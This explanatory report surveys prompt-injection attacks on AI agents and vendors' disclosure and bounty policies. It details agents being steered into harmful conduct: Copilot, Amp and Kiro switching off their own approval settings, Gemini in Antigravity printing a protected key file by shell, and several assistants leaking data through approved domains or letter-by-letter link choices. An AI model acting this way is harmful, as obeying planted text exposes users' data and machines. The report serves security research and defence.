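Most of the series concerned coding agents. Some run on the programmer's own computer, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Amp, and Amazon's Q Developer and Kiro. Others run in the cloud, such as OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Devin and OpenHands. The series also covered ChatGPT, Manus (a general-purpose agent), research agents and one of Anthropic's MCP servers.

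Rehberger had first thought of such a series in 2023, while finding flaws in ChatGPT's plugins. He wrote in his announcement that he wanted developers and users to recognise common mistakes, and to question marketing claims about systems that nobody yet knew how to build securely. He had reported every flaw to the vendor beforehand. *The Month of AI Bugs* (Embrace the Red, 2025), the series website, adds that he wanted to hold unresponsive vendors to account and that the industry needed to fix flaws faster. Publishing the flaws together also made it harder for any vendor to treat its own as an isolated mistake.

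The first post returned to the check on image addresses that OpenAI introduced in 2023. Willison (2025) explains in *The Summer of Johann* that the check approved a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone could rent storage and read its access logs, so an attacker could use an image address there to collect ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has since closed that route. Four other posts dealt with invisible characters in Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf. Amp's makers fixed the problem, but Rehberger reported in December that Google's models still obeyed text written in these characters, almost two years after he first told the company.

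### Agents that grant themselves permission

A coding agent has to write files, and its own settings are often files too, which may be in the same folder as the code. If the agent can edit its settings without asking the user, an attacker can get it to turn off the approval step and then take actions the user would want to stop.

Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* gives the clearest example. Copilot's agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, could write to project files without approval and saved the changes immediately. One of the project's settings could turn off all requests for confirmation. Rehberger put instructions in a source code file and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot changed the setting, then ran a command on the computer without asking for permission. The command only opened a calculator, but Rehberger also showed that the attack could install malicious software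 and give an attacker control of the machine.

Copilot had been running with approvals on until the attacker's text turned them off. The user had not chosen "Always Allow" or approved anything by mistake.

Rehberger reported this on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, which at least two other researchers had found independently. The company released a fix on 12 August and gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-53773.

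Amp had the same weakness. According to Embrace the Red's *Amp Code*, the agent could add commands to its own allow-list or add a malicious MCP server that would run the attacker's program. Sourcegraph, which makes Amp, fixed this promptly after a report in July. Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro* describes the same two routes in Kiro, which Rehberger tested on the day Amazon released it.

Amazon and Rehberger disagree about how exposed Kiro's users were. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), stated in its advisory that an attacker needed access to the local system to plant the instructions. Rehberger found that the instructions could arrive in source code, an uploaded image or the result of a tool call, all of which can come from a stranger. His account is more convincing, since Kiro is meant to read such material. AWS also acknowledged that the attack worked in Kiro's Supervised mode, so choosing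 closer control did not protect users.

Other agents already had permission to run commands that turned out to be dangerous. Claude Code asked the user before running most commands, but not before running a few that check network connections. These commands look up a website's name, and the request reaches a server controlled by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a name can therefore have the agent add a secret to it, then read the secret in the server's records. Amazon Q Developer had the same problem and also allowed a file search command that could start other programs.

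Rehberger calls the common pattern the "AI Kill Chain". A prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, which then makes tool calls without anyone's approval. The last post in the series combined several of these flaws in AgentHopper, an experimental virus. A programmer's agent reads an infected repository and runs the attacker's program, which copies the planted instructions into the programmer's other repositories and uploads those repositories for colleagues to download. The planted text contained separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro. Rehberger added an approval step to keep the virus from spreading beyond his test repositories.

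### Repairs that left other settings open

Rehberger advised Microsoft that Copilot should not change any file until a person had approved the change. He had found other files that could lead to the same result, including one that defines automatic tasks and one that lists MCP servers. He also noticed that programmers often use several agents on one project, so an agent that cannot edit its own settings may still be able to edit another agent's.

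On 27 November Ari Marzouk, one of the researchers who had independently found the original flaw, announced that he had bypassed Microsoft's fix and that Microsoft had released another. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post. The following month The Hacker News (2025) reported related flaws in Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed that let planted text change a code editor's settings and run an attacker's program. Anthropic responded to the problem in Claude Code with a security warning.

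Kiro's problem also returned. The editor lists its MCP servers in a file, with the command that starts each one, and reloads the file whenever it changes. Intezer (2026) showed in July 2026 that an attacker could again use this file to run programs, despite Kiro's approval system. Intezer argued that the platform itself has to protect such high-risk actions. Blocking one dangerous setting at a time is a weak defence when new versions keep adding settings. Storing all settings where the agent cannot change them would be stronger, but users would then have to make legitimate changes themselves.

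### Flaws still open at publication

Vendors' responses varied widely, as the dates for four products show.

| Product and flaw | Reported in 2025 | Response | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, data theft through website lookups | 26 May | Fixed 6 June | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot, switching off approvals | 29 June | Fixed 12 August | Yes |
| Amazon Q Developer, running programs through file search | 5 July | Fixed 17 July, advisory 7 October | No |
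| Devin, data theft and other flaws | 6 April | Acknowledged, then no answer for more than 120 days | No record of one in Rehberger's posts |

Amazon fixed its flaw in 12 days but took almost 12 more weeks to issue an advisory. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* notes that the flaw had the same impact as the one in Copilot, yet only Microsoft issued a CVE. Amazon Q Developer is an extension with more than a million downloads. Without a CVE, companies would have had no standard way to scan for computers still running the old version.

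Rehberger's summaries do not give a total for the flaws that were unfixed when he published them. Halfway through the month, Willison wrote that vendors had failed to fix an "alarming number" within 90 or 120 days. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper that followed the series, documents more than two dozen vulnerabilities and vendor responses ranging from quick fixes to no response at all. It warns that vendors are coming to treat insecure design as normal while shifting responsibility to users.

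Cognition, which makes Devin, is the best-documented case of a vendor that stopped responding to researchers. Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025) and two further posts record that Cognition acknowledged the reports within days but never answered questions about a fix. HiddenLayer had similar trouble with Windsurf. Its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes an attack that stole a secret from a project even with automatic execution off. HiddenLayer reported the attack on 1 August, followed up on 14 August, had still heard nothing by 18 September and published on 17 October.

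Willison thought that fixing most of the remaining flaws would make the products much less useful, and that some of the systems were "simply insecure as designed". Devin is useful partly because it works alone, with a command line, a browser and open access to the internet. In *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (Embrace the Red, 2025), Rehberger recommended blocking internet access by default and letting users permit particular sites. Programmers would then have to decide in advance which sites Devin needed, and approve others whenever a task required them.

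## Data leaving through approved addresses, September 2025 to July 2026

Rehberger recommended that Devin block internet access by default and let users allow specific sites. This is an exit control, a limit on where data can go. Ordinary software enforces the limit, regardless of what an attacker has tricked the model into writing.

It is easy to steal data through agents without such a limit. In October 2025 the security team at the browser company Brave tested Fellou, a browser with a built-in agent. They told it to open a page containing planted instructions. Fellou then opened the user's Gmail, read the title of the latest email and visited an address containing that title. Willison, who reported the test, could not tell whether Fellou's makers had fixed the problem.

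Willison argued for exit controls in a reply to an article in The Economist, which urged AI developers to allow for error as Victorian engineers had. Those engineers could not be sure of the quality of their iron, so they made their structures stronger than necessary. Willison agreed with most of this but not as an approach to security. He argued that stopping 99 per cent of attacks "is a failing grade" because a determined attacker will find one that gets through.

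Software that checks a list of approved addresses always blocks addresses missing from the list, but an attacker may still be able to send data out through an approved one. EchoLeak had already done this through a Microsoft Teams address, and from September 2025 researchers found several more products with approved addresses that an attacker could use.

### An approved domain that had expired

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce product adds AI agents that can look up those records and answer questions about them. These companies can also put a Web-to-Lead form on their public website, and whatever a visitor types into it becomes a new record, called a lead.

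In an attack named ForcedLeak, Sasi Levi and the security company Noma typed instructions into such a form. The instructions took effect when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. Noma had worded them as a list of questions, which the agent is meant to answer. The first was how many leads there were, and the second was what colour red and yellow make, presumably to test whether the agent would answer something unrelated to its job. The third was what the leads' email addresses were. The last was a request for an image whose web address included all of those email addresses.

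Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the browser from loading the image, but it still approved my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had lapsed. The researchers bought the domain, for five dollars according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*, and the email addresses appeared in their server's log. The trade site Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying the theft "would have been impossible" without this gap. An attacker could have found the gap too, since a browser receives the policy with the page and anyone can check whether a domain is for sale.

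Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer security centre. Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its policy. On 8 September it added a second control, Trusted URLs. The flaw became public on 25 September. BeyondMachines gives it a CVSS score of 9.4 and describes the CVE as pending.

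Trusted URLs goes further than the policy did because it also covers links that an employee would have to click. It checks the agent's output before the employee sees it and, according to The Hacker News (2025), keeps the agent from sending output to any address not on the list. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity Labs bypassed the control with website name lookups less than a year after its introduction, and that Salesforce closed the gap in August 2026.

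### Approved services that store a stranger's data

A vendor can prevent another ForcedLeak by checking who owns each domain on its approved list. This check would not have helped in three other cases, where the domain belonged to the company the vendor expected, but that company offered a service that outsiders could use to collect data.

The clearest example is an attack on Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent that Google released in November 2025. PromptArmor made a web page disguised as a guide to connecting a program to an Oracle product, and hid instructions on it in letters one pixel high. The instructions described a tool for drawing a picture of the programmer's code. To use it, the agent had to visit a web address containing a summary of the code, a few extracts and the programmer's keys for Amazon's cloud service.

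Antigravity normally doesn't open files that the programmer has marked as not to be shared, and the keys were in one of these. Gemini, the model running the agent, tried two of its file tools, but neither could open the file. It then printed the file by running a command on the computer.

The last barrier was an allow-list of sites the agent's browser could visit. Google's default list included webhook.site, a service developers use to see what their programs are sending. Anyone can create an address there and read every request that reaches it, so an allow-list that includes it gives little protection against data theft.

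Another researcher had already reported a related leak to Google, in which Antigravity sent data out through image addresses, and said that Google called this intended behaviour. In 2023 Google had fixed an image leak in Bard within about a month. Rehberger, who found several more flaws in Antigravity, pointed out that Google's page for bug hunters lists two of the tool's weaknesses as "known issues". Planted instructions can steal data through the browser agent, and they can also cause code to run. Google says it is working on both weaknesses but pays no bounty for reports of them.

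Programmers can learn of the danger from the listing, but only if they think to check a page written for security researchers. Willison advises them to assume that an attack may succeed and to limit the damage. Any key that a coding agent can read should belong to a test account with a strict spending limit, not to the account that runs the company's real service.

In January 2026 Willison described an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, a hostile email in the inbox made it collect text from dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. The assistant then put the text into an image address on docs.google.com, a site Superhuman had approved.

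Superhuman's Content Security Policy approved that domain, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can accept answers through its web address, so when the browser requested the "image", it submitted the victim's emails as answers to the attacker's form. Rehberger had used another Google service, Apps Script, in much the same way against Bard. Willison credits Superhuman with treating the report as urgent and issuing a fix, but does not say what the fix changed.

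Two days later, a case emerged in which the vendor's own service received the data. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, can contact only a short list of domains by default. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list includes the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. Customers can upload files there and retrieve them later, using a key that identifies them.

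PromptArmor put an attacker's API key in the planted instructions. The agent used that key to upload the victim's files to the approved address, which stored them in the attacker's account. The domain was trustworthy and belonged to the vendor, but the list of approved addresses didn't restrict whose key the agent could use. A stricter control would let the agent contact the API only with its own user's key.

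Anthropic had already received a report about this route. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described how a planted instruction could make Claude save the user's last conversation in a file, then upload it with the attacker's key. Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report as out of scope, but later confirmed that it was in scope. The security company Oasis used the same route in an attack it named Claudy Day. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* notes that Claude's restrictions had blocked the usual routes but left this one open.

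The Claudy Day attack hid instructions in a link that opened Claude with a request already typed in. According to TechNadu's *The Claudy Day Vulnerability Chains Prompt Injection, Open Redirects, and Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic had fixed this flaw and was still working on the others. Willison's post on Claude Cowork doesn't mention a reply from Anthropic.

### A message to the user's own inbox

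Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product despite the name, could email its own user without asking for approval. This route seemed even safer, since the emails would contain only information the user was already allowed to see.

But an email can contain images, and in the attack that Willison reported in May 2026, the program displaying the email loaded them from outside websites. Planted instructions could make the agent write an email with private data in an image address. When the user opened it, the program requested the image and sent the data to the attacker as part of the address. Microsoft had controlled who received the email but had overlooked the image request made when it was displayed.

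The attacker could obtain a document of any length by leaking only a few dozen characters through the image address. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. If the agent put one of these links in the address, the attacker could use it to download the complete file.

Willison's report includes no response from Microsoft. Asking the user to approve each message would probably be a weak fix, because few people would hesitate to approve a message addressed to themselves. Blocking external images in everything the agent sends would work regardless of the message's content.

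### A request from OpenAI's servers

In most of the cases so far, the victim's browser or mail program made the request that carried the data. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the request came from OpenAI. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads many sources and writes a report on them. Users could connect it to their Gmail and let it browse the web in the same task.

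The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with instructions in tiny or white type. When the user asked Deep Research to work with their mail, it read the instructions, looked up an employee's name and address in the inbox, and added them to the end of a URL belonging to Radware. It then opened that URL with its own browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

A Content Security Policy has no effect on a request that does not come from the user's browser. The victim's employer could not have seen the theft on its network either, because only the user's normal connection to ChatGPT passed through it. BeyondMachines contrasts this attack with EchoLeak, which also ended with a request from a server but needed the victim's browser to load an image first. Radware tested Gmail and warned that any other source a user had connected to ChatGPT was exposed in the same way.

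Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI confirmed on 3 September that it had resolved the issue, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it would open addresses only exactly as it had received them and would refuse to add anything to them, even if told to. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that the model could no longer join words or names to an address, so ShadowLeak stopped working. An allow-list of websites would have been a poor fix because a research agent has to visit sites that nobody can name in advance.

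### One prepared address for each letter

On 8 January 2026 Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack that stole data without changing any address. The attacker's email contained a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT had to find the secret, convert it to lower case and open the matching addresses in order. To send the name "Zvika", it opened the address for z, then the one for v, and so on. The attacker read the name from the order of requests in the server's log. In a version that SecurityWeek describes, the data left before the user saw any answer.

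Every request complied with OpenAI's rule, because ChatGPT opened each address exactly as it appeared in the email. The choice and order of the addresses encoded the information. Rehberger had used the same trick in December 2023 to get past OpenAI's first check on images.

OpenAI patched this in December 2025, according to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that the agent would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index. An address that an attacker has just invented for one theft should fail this test. A dishonest owner's page could still pass, because the test only checks whether a page is publicly known.

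### Claude's rule for fetching web pages

Anthropic had chosen a similar rule before either of Radware's findings became public. Willison (2025) examined the rule on 10 September 2025 in *Claude API*, a post about web_fetch, a new tool that lets Claude read web pages. The tool can only request pages, so it could send data out only in the address.

Anthropic's documentation allowed Claude to give the tool only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, the results of the developer's own tools, or the results of an earlier search or fetch. Software outside the model enforces this rule, presumably by looking for an exact match.

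An attacker might use a web page to tell Claude to add Anna's bank balance, 48200, to the end of the attacker's web address and open the result. The software blocks the request because that address appears nowhere in the conversation until Claude writes it. The attacker can't put the full address on the page beforehand because they don't know the balance.

Willison thought this gave good protection against the usual attacks but saw two gaps. Many developers build programs that paste outside text into the user's message, so an attacker's address in that text counts as the user's own. A developer's tools can also return results that contain hostile addresses. Anthropic warned of a "residual risk" and advised against using the tool where Claude handled both sensitive data and untrusted text. Developers who wanted more certainty could limit the tool to named domains.

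Ayush Paul, a software developer, found a larger gap in Claude's ordinary chat app, which he describes in *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026). He was interested in how much information the app held about its users. Claude writes a daily summary of a user's recent conversations and adds it to the context of each new conversation. It can also search the full history. An attacker who planted text on a web page could therefore reach years of personal details, even if the user had not connected email or files.

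Paul first set up a website and confirmed that a visit from Claude showed up in its log. He then asked Claude to open an address on the site that ended with his name, and the tool refused. After some testing he worked out which addresses it would accept in the app:

1. An address that the user had typed.
2. An address returned by a web search.
3. An address linked from a page that Claude had already fetched.

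The third kind lets Claude click through a website as a person would, but it also lets the website's owner decide which addresses Claude can open next. Paul built a home page with one link for each letter of the alphabet. The page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab", "ac" and so on, and his server created each new page when Claude requested it. He told Claude to spell his name by following the links, and the log showed it visiting "a", "ay", "ayu" and eventually "ayush-paul".

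Paul had made that request himself, so he still had to get Claude to do the same for a stranger. Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude treated a story about a loyalty scheme as suspicious. He succeeded with a fake coffee shop site behind a fake security check. On the page, he claimed that Cloudflare, a company that protects many real websites from automated visitors, now let AI assistants in if they identified their user. He gave the limits of Claude's own tool as the reason for spelling the user's name one letter at a time.

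Claude passed on Paul's name, his employer and his home town, which is a common answer to security questions. The site showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the address would have seen nothing odd.

Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic has since stopped web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches. The documentation had listed earlier fetches as a permitted source of addresses for ten months, and Willison had read it closely without noticing that fetches could be chained.

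### How much a choice of links gives away

If a page offers *k* links and the attacker has no idea which one Claude will choose, the choice reveals log₂ *k* bits of information. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. For the 26 letters of the alphabet this is

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits.

A ten-letter name takes ten such choices, which can carry up to 47 bits, enough to distinguish about 141 trillion combinations. A real name contains less information because some letters are much more likely than others, but the attacker still learns the whole name.

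Claude has to fetch the home page before it can choose the first letter, so a ten-character name takes 11 fetches. Paul's own name is that length, with nine letters and a hyphen, and he had added a 27th link for the hyphen. Submitting the finished name on a separate page of the coffee shop site took a 12th fetch.

A site can reduce the number of visits it needs by putting more links on each page. With a link for each of the 676 pairs of letters, each choice carries 9.4 bits and the same name takes five choices. Anna's balance also takes five choices, but with only ten links on each page. An attacker can learn which of the 50 American states someone lives in from a single page with 50 links.

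Leaking a secret of *b* bits takes at least *b* / log₂ *k* choices, each among *k* links. Limiting fetches or links therefore slows the theft but cannot eliminate it, because even a choice between two links reveals one bit.

This is still much better than letting an agent write its own addresses. Rehberger's image attacks of 2023 could send a summary of a whole conversation in one request. Sending a 2,000-character email through Paul's site would take about 2,000 choices, and Claude probably wouldn't finish, nor would the user wait. The rule made it impractical to steal long documents, but attackers could still steal names, passwords and account balances.

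ZombieAgent's 37 addresses carried slightly more data per request, about 5.2 bits, but less reliably, because the attacker would get a misspelt word if two requests arrived in the wrong order. On Paul's site each address contained all the letters sent so far, so the last line of the log was enough to recover the text.

### What each repair closed

The repairs differ in how much an attacker would have to change to get data out again.

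| Repair | Routes it closed | Routes it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce takes back the expired domain | That domain | Any other weak entry on the list |
| Salesforce adds Trusted URLs | Links and images at all unlisted addresses | Name lookups, until August 2026 |
| OpenAI's rule after ShadowLeak | All addresses to which ChatGPT adds data | A choice among prepared addresses |
| OpenAI's rule after ZombieAgent | Prepared addresses in emails, unless publicly indexed | Indexed addresses |
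| Anthropic stops web_fetch from following links | All chains of links on fetched pages | Addresses from users and searches |

All but the first of these fixes closed a class of routes, so an attacker could not get round them by renting a different server or rewording the planted text, and had to find a different kind of route. Radware and Paul each found one because the earlier rules covered addresses that a model invents, whereas their attacks let the model choose among addresses that the attacker had prepared.

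It is harder to judge the products whose approved lists included a service attackers could use. Superhuman could remove docs.google.com from its list, and Google could remove webhook.site, but an attacker could then look for another approved site that stores what it receives. Rejecting all outside images, as Mistral did in 2024, would close the image route entirely. The equivalent fix for Claude Cowork would be to check the account as well as the domain. The API exit reappeared in Claudy Day, which suggests that fixing how attackers got in was not enough.

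In *The Read-Only Lie*, the commentator dyb makes a stronger objection to the web_fetch repair. Anthropic closed that particular channel, dyb argues, but a tool that only reads pages still sends information out each time it requests one. This is correct, and it applies to every agent that can browse while holding private data. The repair still helps, because an attacker who cannot supply the next set of links has far fewer choices.

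Later findings support dyb's broader point. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a since-patched way around OpenAI's restricted mode. In December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three new ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The broader repairs also inconvenience users more. If Anna asks Claude to read a supplier's home page and then the price list linked from it, Claude can no longer follow the link. She has to paste in the address herself or hope a search finds it. Taking back a domain for five dollars did not inconvenience users this way, which helps explain why a vendor might try the narrow repair first.

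## Disclosure policies and legal protection, 2018 to 2026

A vendor has to accept that a report describes a flaw before it can choose between a narrow repair and a broad one. Anthropic at first closed Rehberger's report on file uploads through its API as out of scope, and OpenAI initially called ChatGPT's image leak a feature. Many vendors state which reports they accept in a disclosure policy, a public document that can also cover how researchers may test, what the vendor pays and when researchers may publish.

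### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the companies from nine product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web and the standard file where websites list security contacts.

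The researchers found 168 policies and divided each into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal promises. Forty-eight policies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two researchers first labelled the same 100 units independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team also compared archived versions of the 48 policies to see when the AI clauses appeared.

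Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36 per cent) had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security reports. About 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact. AI flaws were mentioned by 18 per cent of vendors. Among companies that make their own models, 48 per cent mentioned them and 8 per cent had no channel.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

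- **Proactive** (46 vendors). Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain how they judge them. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, only list AI products or flaws. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.
- **Silent** (115 vendors). Their policies do not address AI flaws.
- **Restrictive** (103 vendors). This group consists of the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

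The profiles imply that 53 policies mention AI, not 48, and the paper does not explain the difference. The restrictive group also combines companies that decided against AI reports with start-ups that never set up a security contact. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI may still act on AI reports. Cursor, for example, has fixed flaws that let a prompt injection run programs. But a researcher cannot tell in advance how such a vendor will respond.

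Among the policies that do take a position, the result depends heavily on how they describe the flaw.

| Description of the flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Breach of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
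| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A researcher who steals email through an assistant could reasonably use any of the first five descriptions. No vendor excluded unauthorised data access, but four excluded prompt injection, the technique behind most of the thefts in the previous sections. Researchers would therefore do well to open a report with what was stolen instead of how it was stolen. The numbers are small, though, and describing the result does not guarantee acceptance, since two vendors excluded data leakage and two excluded information disclosure.

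Only 33 bounty programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than its highest bounty for other flaws.

Most AI clauses are recent. The earliest that the researchers found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems from its bounty. The second is a note by the software company Asana accepting reports of prompt injection, which they date to June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Both dates are doubtful, because Willison did not coin the term "prompt injection" until September 2022. Only three vendors made AI-related changes in 2021 and 2022, seven did in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024. More than 15 had done so in 2025 by August, seven of them for the first time.

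### A leak and a jailbreak

Many policies distinguish between changing what a model writes and causing a security effect, such as exposing someone's data or acting through their account. Microsoft (2023) drew this distinction most clearly in a severity scale for AI flaws, which it introduced in August 2023 so that its engineers and outside researchers could judge reports by the same criteria.

Suppose a stranger's email makes Anna's AI assistant send the stranger her firm's bank balance by including it in an image's web address. Under a November 2024 version of its severity scale, Microsoft rates this as Critical, the highest level, because the theft affects someone other than the attacker and needs no click. If Anna had to click a link, Microsoft would rate it as Important, one level lower.

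A user who persuades the same assistant to explain how to make an illegal drug has jailbroken it. The answer may be dangerous, but it doesn't expose anyone else's data or change anyone else's account. Microsoft treats such a jailbreak as a content issue and assesses it separately.

Google gives the most detailed reasons for the distinction. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and that a model may have an infinite number of them. Only the first reason separates a jailbreak from the theft of Anna's balance. The other two also apply to planted emails, since an attacker can word one in countless ways and two that look different may exploit the same weakness.

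The distinction works less well when the text of an answer causes the loss. In one of Bargury's 2024 demonstrations, a planted message changed the bank details in Copilot's answer so that an employee would pay the attacker. On a literal reading of Microsoft's scale, this is a content issue because the attacker manipulated only the output. Google's current programme seems to handle such cases better, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "phishing enablement" among the flaws the programme accepts.

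A researcher may also find a weakness before finding its worst use. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report of false memories in ChatGPT as a safety issue, and a month later he used the same weakness to steal conversations. Judging reports by their demonstrated effect filters out trivial ones, but it can delay a fix until someone builds a more harmful attack.

A vendor can exclude jailbreaks from its security bounty and still consider them harmful. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that reliably extracts detailed information about biological threats, according to its undated help page *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has dealt with it.

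### The rules of four large vendors

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, covers Copilot for personal accounts. Google announced a separate bounty for AI flaws on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, and Anthropic published the current version of its bug bounty policy on 7 May 2026.

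| Vendor | Injection through outside content | Top payment for data theft | Proof required | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | In scope if it affects another user's security | $8,000, or $12,000 as information disclosure | Works on the latest version | Separate coordinated disclosure rules |
| Google | In scope for data theft and harmful actions | $15,000 before bonuses | Verified by the reporter | After reasonable notice and time for a fix |
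| OpenAI | In scope if it reliably hijacks a victim's agent | $7,500 | Works at least half the time | After a fix or sufficient mitigation |
| Anthropic | Not named | No amount in the policy | Working proof with steps to reproduce it | After Anthropic's written confirmation |

Of the four, only Microsoft has a published scale that rates prompt injection by name. It classes prompt injection as inference manipulation, a category in which even a Critical flaw earns at most $8,000. A Critical flaw that lets an attacker inject program code into the same product can earn $30,000. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest single award, so a researcher who shows that prompt injection can be used to steal data can earn more if Microsoft also accepts the report as information disclosure.

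Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product that EchoLeak affected, from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only for participants in a hacking event. Someone who finds a similar flaw outside those dates may still be paid under Microsoft's general rules. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that these rules now cover any critical flaw that affects Microsoft's services and has no other award, even if the flaw is in another company's code.

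Google's AI bug bounty programme pays more for reports of unauthorised actions than for reports of data theft. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product earns up to $20,000, whereas one that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists Search, Gemini and Workspace among the flagship products and puts the coding agent Jules in a lower tier. Bonuses for novelty and a good report can raise the top award to $30,000. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo's abstract for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, confirms that the programme covers data theft and harmful actions caused by indirect prompt injection.

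This is clearer than Google's earlier rules, which handled AI flaws as "abuse risks". The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025, distinguish these from security flaws, which need a fix. An abuse risk is often part of how a feature works and needs safeguards against misuse at scale. This second description fits prompt injection fairly well as a weakness of models, but Anna would expect Google to fix an assistant that sent her bank balance to a stranger.

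Google's payments for AI flaws grew from just over $50,000 by December 2024 to $890,000 by the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. A large part came from one invitation-only event in Tokyo, for which Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. The total is therefore a poor guide to what an uninvited researcher can expect to earn.

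OpenAI has changed its position the most. Under its July 2024 bounty rules, it normally paid nothing for model issues and sent researchers to a feedback form. Under the 2026 programme, it pays for reports of attacks in which outside text takes over its browser, ChatGPT Agent or similar products and makes them leak data or do harm. Jailbreaks remain excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top payment at $7,500, for serious, consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear suggested fixes.

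Anthropic's policy is the least specific about injection. It covers flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. An attack like the one on Claude Cowork involves both kinds of problem, because the model follows instructions in a stranger's text and the network rules let the files out. Anthropic's older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models altogether, which would seem to rule out much prompt injection research if Anthropic applied it strictly.

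The policy is much more specific about Claude Code. Anthropic warns that while it works on a broader fix, it will probably close reports about bypassing the agent's permission requests as duplicates. It also holds users responsible if they let the agent edit files automatically and another program then runs one of those files. Microsoft may not pay for types of flaw that it is already investigating broad mitigations for, and Google pays nothing for two known weaknesses in Antigravity. Vendors have good reason not to pay repeatedly for reports of the same underlying cause, but none of these rules limits how long the broader fix may take. Until it arrives, researchers have less reason to look for dangerous new variants.

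### How often an attack has to work

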